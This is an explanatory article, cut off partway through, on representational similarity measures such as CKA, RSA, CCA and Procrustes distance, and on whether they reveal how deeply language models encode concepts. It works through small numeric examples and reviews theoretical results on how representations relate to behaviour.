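# Using representational similarity measures to assess how concepts are encoded in language models

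## What a similarity score measures, and what "deeply encoded" could mean

Representational similarity measures are statistics that compare the internal activity of two systems that process information. A researcher gives both systems the same inputs, records the pattern of activity each input produces, and computes one number for how alike the two sets of patterns are. The systems can be two brains, a brain and a computer model of it, two artificial neural networks, or a single network before and after some training.

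The approach took its present form in neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it because the units of a computer model have no obvious counterparts among the cells or scanner channels of a brain recording, which rules out a unit-by-unit comparison. Researchers can instead compare the pattern of similarities between inputs in each system, which does not require matching units. Researchers who compare neural networks have the same problem, because the 17th neuron of one network bears no particular relation to the 17th neuron of another. They have adopted the idea and added further measures.

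A developer may train a large language model to accept a new fact, to hold to a value such as honesty, or to "unlearn" how to make a poison. Test questions show whether the model's answers changed, but they are much worse at showing whether the training went deep or altered only the answers to questions like those in the test. A similarity score computed from the model's internal activity might show this, depending on what the score responds to and what "deep" means. The word has at least five meanings, and a change can be deep in one sense but not in another.

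### Layers, tokens, representations and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, each a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. It converts each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, an attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" before it. A feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to score every possible next token.

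Each layer adds to the token's vector rather than replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes the running total as a shared channel, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and writes to. The vector after layer ℓ is h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added), where h₀ is the token's starting vector. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, which matters for any claim about where in a model a concept sits.

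A *representation* is the vector at one layer and token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a sentence of ten tokens yields 320 vectors. Researchers often use the last token because each position receives information only from positions before it, so only the last has access to the whole input. *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the last token's vector to represent the entire sentence for this reason. At one layer, a thousand sentences then give a table X of 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Every similarity measure starts from two such tables, X and Y, whose rows correspond to the same sentences in the same order, though the number of columns may differ.

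Barez and colleagues define a *concept* as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise". They add that a network may track concepts that people have no name for. For measurement, it is usually enough to treat a concept as a property that a sentence has or lacks, such as being true, polite or about cooking, and to label each sentence +1 if it has the property and −1 if it doesn't. Many interesting concepts, including honesty, are fuzzier than that, so labeling them this way is already a simplification.

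A *probe* is the standard tool for testing whether a representation encodes a concept. A researcher labels some sentences, runs them through the model, and trains a separate small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the representations. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in a representation by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts "polite" if the sum exceeds a threshold. If a linear probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the concept is linearly readable at that layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure and its pitfalls.

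A probe's success is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the probe may have memorised its examples. To account for this, Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, also trained probes on random labels, which a probe can only get right by memorising, and subtracted that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Linear probes tended to do well on this measure, while more complex probes did badly. Several groups also found that probes can decode a good deal even from networks with random weights. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed probe shows only that the property is not *linearly* readable at the chosen spot, which is weak evidence that the property is absent.

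Training a probe means searching thousands of directions for the one that best separates polite sentences from the rest, even if the model's representations vary little along it. A similarity measure instead uses all the directions together, and most measures give more weight to those along which the representations vary more.

### Five meanings of "deep"

In a network, "deep" has a literal meaning: a concept is deep if it appears many layers after the input. Being deep in this sense doesn't make a concept deep in a figurative sense, such as being important to the output. Suppose the third of a model's 32 layers identifies a prompt as French from its first few words. The concept is very shallow by position, but every word of the reply depends on it. The residual stream also makes a concept's position ambiguous. "The layer where the concept is" could mean the first layer at which a probe can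 read it, the layer at which it is clearest, or the layer that wrote it, and these may be far apart.

*Prominence* is the share of the variation in a layer's representations that is due to the concept. For a two-valued concept, if the thousand sentences are plotted as a cloud of points, with the polite ones in one half and the blunt ones in the other, prominence is the fraction of the cloud's total spread that would vanish if the two halves had the same centre. In a sample of simple sums, half written in English and half in Japanese, language could easily account for most of the spread. If the model writes its answers in digits, language would then be prominent but make no difference to the answer. Prominence also depends on both the model and the sample. If all the sums were in English, the prominence of language would be zero.

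Many people who call a concept deeply encoded probably mean that the model *uses* it, so that its outputs depend on its representation of the concept. A probe can read a concept from a model's representations even if the model doesn't use it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues built training data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so tracking the property couldn't help a network with its task. Probes still learned to read the property from the network's representations. To establish use, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by an *ablation*, which removes a direction or component from the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a "feature", which must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. They also warn that a direction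 which steers a model towards refusing a request may be only one of several places where the model represents refusal, so a model may still use a concept even if an ablation changes nothing.

A model may use a concept in one setting but not in another. *Generality* is how far from its original context the model applies the concept. Suppose a model learns from new training documents that a certain river flows north. When asked which way the river flows, it answers "north", and it stops giving that answer if the relevant direction is removed from its activations. But when asked to plan a canoe trip, it plans for the party to drift south. The model uses the new fact to answer the direct question but doesn't apply it to the trip.

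The remaining sense is *resistance to change*, or how much argument, prompting or training it takes to override or remove the concept. A chatbot's politeness may affect its replies on every subject, yet disappear when a user adds "answer rudely". Conversely, a narrow habit that appears only after one odd phrase could survive a great deal of retraining. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies how deeply language models believe facts implanted by training. The practical concern there is mostly generality and resistance, since a fact that the model abandons at the first follow-up question is of little use to whoever implanted it.

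The five properties may still usually occur together. If prominent concepts in real models also turned out to be the ones that are used, general and hard to change, then an easily computed measure of prominence could stand in for measures of all five. The definitions don't imply this link, so it has to be tested empirically.

### What to compare a model with

A similarity score needs two sides, and what a researcher may infer from it depends heavily on what stands on the other side.

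The most direct choice is to compare the layer with the concept itself. One builds a representation from the labels, in which two sentences are alike if they share a label and unlike otherwise, and measures how closely the model's layer arranges the sentences in the same way. Belinkov mentions studies that compared representations with linguistic properties in this way, for example to determine the subject of a verb or to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence, and describes the method as a probe without parameters. The method involves no training, so there is no classifier that could have memorised the answers, but it also doesn't search the layer for the concept. A high score therefore supports the inference that the concept is prominent, meaning that it organises the layer, but a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The concept may occupy a direction that accounts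 for little of the layer's variation but that a probe would find easily.

Questions about implanted or unlearned knowledge can be studied by comparing a model with itself before and after training. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), a study of how networks lose old skills while learning new ones, lists comparing the same network with different parameters among the uses of similarity measures. Computing the score at each layer shows where training changed the representations. But the score describes the layer as a whole, so a score near 1 doesn't establish that a newly learned fact is superficial, or that knowledge remains after unlearning. Deleting one small concept might hardly change the layer's overall representations, while a change of writing style might shift them all and leave the concept intact.

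The other side of the comparison can also be a different model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argued from such comparisons that networks become more alike as they get larger, even when one handles text and another images. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this literature, collects many cases of independently trained networks with similar representations, and some where the similarity is only partial. For example, image networks trained with and without human labels resemble one another in their middle layers but diverge in the final ones. The reasoning is that two networks with different starting points and different training are unlikely to share a structure by accident, so agreement points to something in the data or the task. One could call a concept deeply encoded if many models arrange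 their inputs by it, but agreement between models doesn't establish this for any particular concept, because it may come entirely from other concepts the models share.

Human judgements can take the place of the second model. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* uses judgements about 1,854 everyday objects in which people pick the odd one out of three. The similarity of two objects is the probability that people would reject the third, averaged over all possible third objects. Because the number of triplets is enormous, these probabilities are estimated from a statistical model of the choices. The paper then correlates the resulting table of similarities with tables derived from brain activity. The same procedure, with a language model's layer in place of the brain recording, shows whether the model sorts the objects roughly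 as people do. A high score would be reasonable evidence that the model and people draw many of the same distinctions among those objects, but it would not show whether the model's answers depend on those distinctions.

### Five measures and what each ignores

Since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, a useful measure has to ignore some differences between X and Y, but measures differ in which ones they ignore. Each table can be pictured as a cloud of points, one per sentence. A *rotation*, which here includes reflections, keeps all distances between points the same. *Uniform scaling* enlarges or shrinks the cloud by one factor. An *invertible linear map* can stretch, squeeze and shear the cloud by different amounts in different directions, but it doesn't completely flatten any direction, so another linear map can undo the change.

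In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), the method proposed in 2008, researchers first tabulate the distances between each system's representations of every pair of inputs (499,500 pairs for a thousand sentences). They then correlate the two systems' tables, usually by rank, so that the score is 1 if both systems put the pairs in the same order from most alike to least alike. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that the distance table records which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. With Euclidean distances, rotating or uniformly scaling a representation does not change the rank-based score. Many studies instead use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two vectors. Rotation can then change the score, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in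 Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) points out.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) owes its popularity in machine learning to Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. One first centres the columns, subtracting from each its own average. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

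where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX records how one column of Y varies together with one column of X, and the numerator adds up the squares of all of them. The same number also has a reading in terms of sentences. XXᵀ is the table of inner products between sentences, and an inner product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. Multiplying XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry and adding up the results gives exactly ‖YᵀX‖². CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables of inner products. It runs from 0 to 1, and it ignores rotation and uniform scaling but no other linear map. When vectors are long and sentences few, raw CKA comes out well above zero even for unrelated data, which is why Murphy and colleagues insist on a debiased version and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic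 Representation Hypothesis*, rescale scores against those from shuffled inputs.

*Neighbour overlap* compares only each sentence's nearest neighbours. For each sentence, we list the k nearest sentences in X and the k nearest in Y, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all sentences. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that the score depends on which sentences are neighbours, not on how far away they are. Rotation, uniform scaling and any distortion that preserves every list of neighbours leave the score unchanged, but a general linear map may well change the lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* adopted this measure after first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind, and justified the change by calling CKA too strict a notion of alignment. This is reasonable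 for that paper's purpose, but it also means that a statement such as "these models are alike" is incomplete without the name of the measure.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) is the most permissive of the group. It finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the sentences. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower table has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Because CCA chooses the weights afresh each time, stretching or shearing either table with an invertible linear map doesn't change the score. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) presents this as a strength, because a layer's output typically passes through a linear map before the network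 uses it again. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives every representation the same score once the vectors are at least as long as the number of sentences and the sentences' vectors are linearly independent. Plain CCA would therefore be useless with 4,096 numbers per vector and a thousand sentences. A variant, SVCCA, avoids the problem by keeping only the largest directions of variation in each table.

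To compute the *Procrustes distance*, one rotates the cloud Y to fit the cloud X as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, which is the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations Q. The distance is zero if the clouds coincide after this rotation. It ignores rotation, but it ignores scaling only if one first brings both clouds to the same overall size, as *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) does.

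| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distances, ranks) | ignores | ignores | responds |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | responds |
| Neighbour overlap | ignores | ignores | responds |
| Canonical correlation | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Procrustes distance | ignores | ignores if both clouds have the same size | responds |

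Researchers have disagreed about the last column of the table, and their disagreement bears directly on depth. A network's next layer multiplies the representation by a table of weights, so applying an invertible map to the representation and its inverse to the weights leaves the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues credit the inventors of SVCCA with the argument that a good measure should therefore ignore such maps. They reply that scale still carries information. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns large directions before small ones, and networks with different random starting points develop similar large directions. A measure that ignores scale gives two networks that match only in their largest directions the same score as two that match only in their smallest.

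Both arguments have merit, but they use different senses of depth. The argument from the unchanged output concerns use, because a small signal can matter as much as a large one if the next layer gives it a large weight. The reply concerns prominence, which is what CKA measures. Kornblith and colleagues show this by splitting each cloud into its principal components, the mutually perpendicular directions along which it varies, each with its own variance. CCA, in its squared form, adds up the squared matches between the components of X and those of Y with equal weight. CKA first multiplies each squared match by the variances of the two components, so a concept encoded in a low-variance component contributes almost nothing to the score.

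### Four sentences

A case small enough to work by hand shows how large the effect can be. Take four sentences that cross a topic t with a concept c. The topic is cooking (t = +1) or travel (t = −1), and the concept is politeness (c = +1 for polite, −1 for blunt):

- "Could you pass the flour, please?" (cooking, polite)
- "Pass the flour." (cooking, blunt)
- "Could you book the train, please?" (travel, polite)
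- "Book the train." (travel, blunt)

Suppose that a layer represents each sentence by two numbers, (3t, c). The four representations are then (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Both columns already average zero. The first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, so politeness accounts for a tenth of the total variance. A linear probe can identify politeness without error from the sign of the second number.

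We can now compare the layer with the concept labels, which form the single column Y = (1, −1, 1, −1). XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(36² + 4²) = 36.2. YᵀY is 4. YᵀX is (0, 4), with a squared norm of 16. CKA is 16 / (36.2 × 4) = 1/√82, or 0.11.

A second network represents the sentences by (3t, 0), so it encodes only their topic. It gives "Pass the flour" and "Could you pass the flour, please?" identical representations, so no probe could do better than chance at telling which one is polite. Yet its CKA with the original layer is 36² / (36.2 × 36) = 9/√82, or 0.99. The original layer therefore scores as almost identical to a network that lacks politeness and almost unrelated to politeness itself, even though it encodes politeness perfectly.

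CKA is not alone in this. The other measures give the following for the same four sentences, with one nearest neighbour for the overlap and both clouds brought to the same size for Procrustes:

| Measure | Layer (3t, 1c) against the concept labels | Layer (3t, 1c) against the network (3t, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| RSA | 0 | 0.87 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
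| Procrustes distance (0 is identical, 1.41 the maximum) | 1.17 | 0.32 |

The zeros occur because the layer places the polite cooking sentence nearest to the blunt cooking sentence, while the labels place it nearest to the polite travel sentence. Canonical correlation does find politeness, because it ignores variance. But it also gives a perfect score to the network that lacks politeness, because it counts only as many directions as the narrower table has, and that table's only direction is topic.

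The same numbers apply when comparing a model before and after training. Suppose (3t, 1c) is the model before it is trained to forget politeness, and (3t, 0) is the model afterwards. The model has completely forgotten politeness, but a CKA of 0.99 would suggest that almost nothing had changed. If the training had instead removed the topic and left politeness intact, CKA would have fallen to 0.11, and an observer might have concluded that politeness was gone.

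The 0.11 also depends on how the layer arranges the rest of its variance, so it doesn't straightforwardly measure the concept's prominence. If the concept has a share p of the variance and a single other direction has the rest, CKA with the labels is p / √(p² + (1 − p)²). That gives 0.71 for p = 0.5 and 0.01 for p = 0.01. If the other nine tenths were spread evenly over nine unrelated distinctions, which would take a larger set of sentences, the score for p = 0.1 would be 0.1 / √(10 × 0.01) = 0.32, nearly three times as high for the same share.

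The four representations don't determine how much the model uses the concept. The next layer could give the second number a large weight or none, and every entry in the table would stay the same. We can also change the score without changing the model's behaviour. If we multiply the second number by 9, so that the layer stores (3t, 9c), and divide the next layer's weight on it by 9, the model's outputs stay the same, but the layer's CKA with the concept labels rises from 0.11 to 0.99.

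## What mathematics says about similar representations and similar behaviour

Rescaling the politeness direction in the four-sentence example changed its score without changing the model's outputs. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much representations can vary while outputs stay the same in two-layer linear networks, the simplest networks that have an internal representation. A table of weights W₁ turns the input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x, and a second table W₂, the *readout*, turns h into the output W₂h. A single table, the product W₂W₁, could do the same job in one step. The mathematics is simple enough to write down every pair of weights that performs a given task equally well and then examine what their hidden representations have in common.

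### Same outputs, different similarities

If W₁ is replaced by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the network gives the same output as before for every input, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁. But the hidden representation changes from h to Qh, and the inner product between sentences i and j changes from hᵢᵀhⱼ to hᵢᵀQᵀQhⱼ. If Q is a rotation, QᵀQ is the identity and the inner products don't change. Most other choices of Q stretch some directions more than others, which alters the table of similarities and any score computed from it.

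In the four-sentence example, let Q have 1/3 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by Q turns the layer (3t, c) into (t, 3c). Changing the readout weights on the two numbers from a and b to 3a and b/3 then keeps the output at 3at + bc. As with the earlier rescaling, CKA with the politeness labels rises from 0.11 to 0.99. CKA between the old and new layers is only 18/82 = 0.22, although no test of behaviour could distinguish the two networks.

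Behaviour can also change while the similarity scores stay the same, since a layer's representations don't depend on the weights applied after them. A training method that suppressed some knowledge by changing only later weights would leave the earlier layers' representations unchanged.

Braun and colleagues show that a network's hidden representations can vary greatly without affecting how well it performs its task. They trained networks to place items in a hierarchy, and found a set of weights that did this perfectly while the hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. They also varied the weights of pairs of networks at random among equally good solutions. The RSA correlation between the two networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function.

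### Solutions that fix the similarities

Braun and colleagues identify two families of solutions that restrict this freedom. A *minimum weight-norm* solution has the smallest sum of squared weights across both layers. A *minimum representation-norm* solution has the smallest sum of squared hidden activations and squared readout weights. Within either family, the only remaining freedom is a rotation, so the training data fully determine the table of similarities. Keeping the overall function W₂W₁ small doesn't restrict the freedom, because Q doesn't affect the product.

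Suppose the network has one output for topic and another for politeness, and the politeness output must equal βc. If the hidden layer stores politeness as sc, the readout weight must be β/s. Over four sentences, the squared activations and the squared weight add up to 4s² + β²/s², which is smallest when s² = |β|/2. The concept's variance in the hidden layer is then proportional to the size of its effect on the output. If the topic output is nine times as large as the politeness output, topic accounts for nine tenths of the variance, as in the layer (3t, c). For solutions that minimise this sum, prominence does indicate use, at least if "use" means the size of the signal that reaches the output.

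A network might end up with a minimum representation-norm solution because it tolerates noise better. Braun and colleagues considered random noise in the weights. Noise in a readout weight changes the output in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies, and noise in the first layer changes it in proportion to the readout weights that follow. Storing politeness as 9c increases the error from readout noise because the activations are larger, while storing it as c/9 increases the error from first-layer noise because the readout weights must be larger. With the noise suitably scaled, exactly the minimum representation-norm solutions have the lowest expected error.

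Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because it passes through both layers and the resulting error depends only on the product W₂W₁, in which Q cancels. Error on new data also depends only on this product. High test accuracy and consistent answers to garbled prompts are therefore not evidence that a network's similarity table reflects what it computes.

These theorems cover linear networks, but the freedom also exists in nonlinear ones. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Its 1,024 hidden units were *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They then rearranged the network's hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted digit for any image in the training set. They also rescaled units, duplicated them or added units with no outgoing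 weights, in ways that preserved the network's function exactly. As noise in the weights increased, test error grew faster in these altered networks than in the original.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give a fuller account for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. The function-preserving changes they study all reduce to adding, duplicating or rescaling features. They take a fixed reference table of similarities, such as one from a brain recording, and ask what range of correlations a network's similarities can have with it while the network computes the same function. For networks with ReLUs or similar units, this range widens as the network gets wider, up to limits that don't depend on the function. If there are few inputs relative to the number of values in each input, those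 limits are typically −1 and 1.

The width needed to guarantee this full range is large, however. For P inputs, it is P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units more than the smallest width that can compute the function, which means 5 extra units for four sentences and 499,499 for a thousand. A narrower network may still have considerable freedom, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model could match every possible table on a large set of sentences. Language models also have steps that restrict the use of Q. Most rescale each token's vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. If Q stretches the vectors, it changes the result of this rescaling in a way that the next weights generally cannot undo. The vectors can still vary freely in directions that later layers barely use.

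Theiss and colleagues also find that, under some conditions, choosing the smallest weights can make the table unique again in nonlinear networks. Features that contribute nothing to the function then disappear from the table, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution.

### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

A defender of similarity scores can reply that training does not pick a network's weights at random from all the equally good ones. Braun and colleagues themselves note that when a network has more weights than it needs, gradient descent seems to favour solutions with special properties, such as small norms. Another reply is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two networks that succeed at a hard task will tend to resemble each other. Cao and Yamins proposed this in 2024 as the *contravariance principle*, and Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn it into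 a set of theorems in *Contravariance Theory*.

Two layers are *weakly aligned* if an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) converts the representations of one into those of the other. They are *strongly aligned* if their individual units also correspond one to one, up to rescaling. Weak alignment alone allows any amount of mixing between units. But each ReLU creates a kink in the network's function where its input crosses zero, and an affine map can neither create nor remove a kink. So if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of the units in between, the kinks must coincide for the layers to match after the nonlinearity, which means the units must match too.

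The guaranteed share of matching units is m/d, where d is the width of the layer and m is the fewest units that a network of that design needs to reach a given level of error. If a task needed 3,000 of a layer's 4,000 units, at least three quarters of the layer's units would match. Another theorem shows that in *minimal* networks, which have no redundant units, weak alignment at the last layer implies strong alignment at the layer before it, and at each earlier layer in turn. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

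The argument depends mostly on two assumptions, which Yamins and Nayebi leave for future work to check. The first is that trained networks are close to minimal. They argue for this indirectly, reasoning that larger language models keep getting better, so the added capacity must be useful. That is plausible, but it's compatible with a good deal of redundancy, and they report no measurement of m/d for any real network. The second assumption is that training doesn't steer networks towards the exceptional cases. Theiss and colleagues object to the original principle on related grounds, arguing that the number of available solutions need not shrink if developers build larger models for harder tasks, as they usually do.

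Even if both assumptions hold, the theorems don't justify relying on raw similarity scores, because matching units can occur in different numbers in the two networks. Duplicating a unit leaves the set of matched units unchanged but gives its feature more weight in RSA and CKA. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that such irrelevant differences can dominate the raw scores and make two networks with the same function and the same features appear arbitrarily different. They propose removing the irrelevant part before comparing. This proposal is in tension with their suggestion that the search for the right metric is "a bit moot", since by their own account the result depends on whether one uses regression, raw CKA or a corrected CKA.

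In transformers, the architecture that most language models use, Yamins and Nayebi obtain strong alignment inside the feed-forward and attention parts, but only weak alignment in the residual stream. Layer-by-layer comparisons take their vectors from the residual stream, and weak alignment allows the kind of stretching that moved CKA from 0.11 to 0.99. Contravariance could therefore explain why two models share a concept even if neither model's similarity table shows how much the concept matters.

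### When similar outputs imply similar representations

Zippering starts from agreement at the last layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (NeurIPS 2025) that whether two models with nearly the same outputs meet that condition depends on how the closeness of their outputs is defined.

In the models studied here, the probability of output y after input x is proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)). In a language model, f(x) is the final representation of the text so far and g(y) is a vector for the candidate next token y. Earlier work had shown that if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to every output after every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map relates their final representations. Canonical correlation between these representations would be 1, although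 CKA could still be low.

Separately trained models never agree exactly, so what matters is approximate agreement, which is usually measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the probability that the first model gives each output. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose representations are far from linearly related. Both models group their inputs into one cluster per label, but they arrange the clusters in different orders. Lengthening the vectors g(y) makes both models more confident in the same top label. In one series of such pairs, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as these vectors became six times as long, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

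The construction works because KL divergence gives almost no weight to improbable outputs. Two models may both give "truck" a very high probability for a photograph but differ on whether "ship" or "horse" is the next most likely label. This difference adds little to the divergence, but it affects where the truck cluster lies relative to the others. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers that differed only in their training run. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, larger than in any of the constructed pairs. The example therefore shows that models can perform equally well with different representations, but not that this happens in practice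 when their outputs are almost identical.

A stricter measure of how differently two models behave does guarantee similar representations when the difference is small enough. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much the differences between two models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and outputs, counting improbable outputs as much as probable ones. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the models' final representations is at most 2Mε, where M is how many numbers each representation vector contains. The bound is informative only when 2Mε is below 1, so for vectors of 4,096 numbers, ε would have to be under about 0.00012. Nielsen and colleagues' image classifiers had vectors of only two numbers, and were still too far apart for the bound to be informative.

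In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations, which fits the idea that scale makes networks more alike. But the theorem covers only the final representations. Nielsen and colleagues say that extending it to earlier layers would first require a result about those layers for models with exactly equal outputs, and no such result exists yet.

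### What a score implies about decoding

A high similarity score might still guarantee that probes could read the same information from both layers, which is a weaker claim than similar behaviour. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that several popular measures are averages over decoding tasks.

They begin with one task. Let z be a list of target values, one per sentence, such as +1 for polite and −1 for blunt. Fit a linear readout of z from the layer X, with a penalty on large weights, and do the same for the layer Y. Each readout produces a list of predictions, and the inner product of the two lists is the *decoding similarity* for that task. When the penalty is on the squared weights, it is proportional to

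zᵀ(XXᵀ)(YYᵀ)z.

If the targets are drawn at random, with equal variance and no correlation between sentences, the average decoding similarity divided by a normalising factor is exactly linear CKA. Penalising the size of the predictions instead of the weights gives canonical correlation in the same way. The two measures treat low-variance directions very differently because reading a faint signal at full strength takes large weights, which only the penalty on weights discourages.

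The average does not show the result for any one concept. The layer (3t, c) and the network (3t, 0) from the earlier example have a CKA of 0.99. The expression above equals 5,184 when the target is topic but zero when it is politeness, which the second network does not carry, so the entire average comes from topic. The problem is worse with a thousand sentences, because almost all random lists of a thousand targets correspond to no concept that anyone would name.

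A CKA score can be close to 1 even when training has completely erased a concept, and only a score of exactly 1 rules out the loss of any concept. If a concept accounts for a share p of a layer's variance, a single other direction accounts for the rest, and training erases the concept, CKA between the old layer and the new one is (1 − p)/√((1 − p)² + p²). This gives 0.99 for p = 0.1 and 0.99995 for p = 0.01, which most published tables would round to 1.

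Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the tasks on which two layers agree most and least. A target that is the same for every sentence cannot be read from any centred layer, so the minimum agreement is never above zero and is not much help. Their formula for a single task is more promising for questions about depth. They suggest it for comparisons that start from a specific hypothesis, and with politeness as the target it would have revealed the loss that CKA did not detect. It still measures only what a probe can read, weighted by variance, and not what the model uses.

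Procrustes distance is stricter than these averages. Harvey and colleagues prove that if it is small, the average squared difference between the two layers' predictions is also small, provided both layers have been suitably normalised. The converse can fail when the layers differ slightly in many directions. If the differences are spread over about 50 directions, the average squared difference can be 0.02 while the Procrustes distance is 1, out of a maximum of 1.41. A small Procrustes distance is therefore better evidence than a high CKA that two layers carry the same information, although both measures could miss a concept that is encoded weakly enough.

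### Moving part of the cloud

CKA can also change greatly while the information that can be read from a representation stays the same. Harvey and colleagues cite *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2023), by Davari, Horoi and colleagues, among works on the limits of geometric comparisons. One such limit is that shifting a subset of the points can change CKA, which follows directly from its formula.

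Suppose a layer represents each of a thousand sentences by (3t, c, 0), and the sentences are divided equally among the four combinations of topic (t) and politeness (c). In an altered version of the layer, the third number is 30 instead of 0 for five sentences from each group. A probe that read politeness from the second number still does so without error, and if the next layer gives the third number no weight, the model's outputs are unchanged. But the third number now has a variance of 900 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 17.6, more than topic and politeness together. CKA between the original layer and the altered one is √(82 / (82 + 17.6²)) = 0.46. If the third number were 100 for those twenty sentences, CKA would be 0.05.

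Shifting a whole class has a similar effect. If every polite sentence moves from 1 to 17 along the politeness direction, a linear classifier only needs its threshold raised from 0 to 8. After centring, the layer is (3t, 9c), and its CKA with the labels rises from 0.11 to 0.99.

Outlying points can also make unrelated layers look alike. Suppose two layers encode entirely different properties of the thousand sentences, with variances of 9 and 1 in each layer, but both push the same twenty sentences out to 30 along a separate direction. Their CKA is 17.6² / (82 + 17.6²) = 0.79, and all of this similarity comes from 2% of the sentences. Neighbour overlap is much less vulnerable, because the other 980 sentences keep almost all of their neighbours. Rank-based RSA is also less vulnerable, because the shift changes the distances of only 19,600 of the 499,500 pairs and the ranks do not depend on how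 far the outliers have moved.

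## How layer, token, width and sample size change the score

Two layers that have nothing in common, not even outlying sentences, can get a CKA close to 1 when the vectors are long and there are few sentences, as is usual with language models. The score also depends on choices that researchers often make out of habit, such as which layer and token to take the vectors from.

### The score of two unrelated layers

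Suppose X and Y each have n rows and d columns, and every number in them is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of YᵀX is then a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. These sums average zero, but their squares average n, and there are d² of them, so ‖YᵀX‖² is about nd². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries are each about n, while the squares of the other entries average n. ‖XᵀX‖² is therefore about dn² + d²n, or nd(n + d), and the same holds for Y. Dividing gives

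CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d).

Murphy and colleagues give the same formula with n + 1 in place of n. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the chance level is 0.95 with 200 sentences, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.09 with 40,000.

This comes from the diagonals of the two tables of inner products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The diagonal of XXᵀ holds each sentence's squared length, about 4,096. The entries off the diagonal are positive or negative at random and typically about 64 in size. With a thousand sentences, the diagonal makes up four fifths of the sum of squares over all million entries. YYᵀ has the same large diagonal, so the two tables match there however the sentences are paired.

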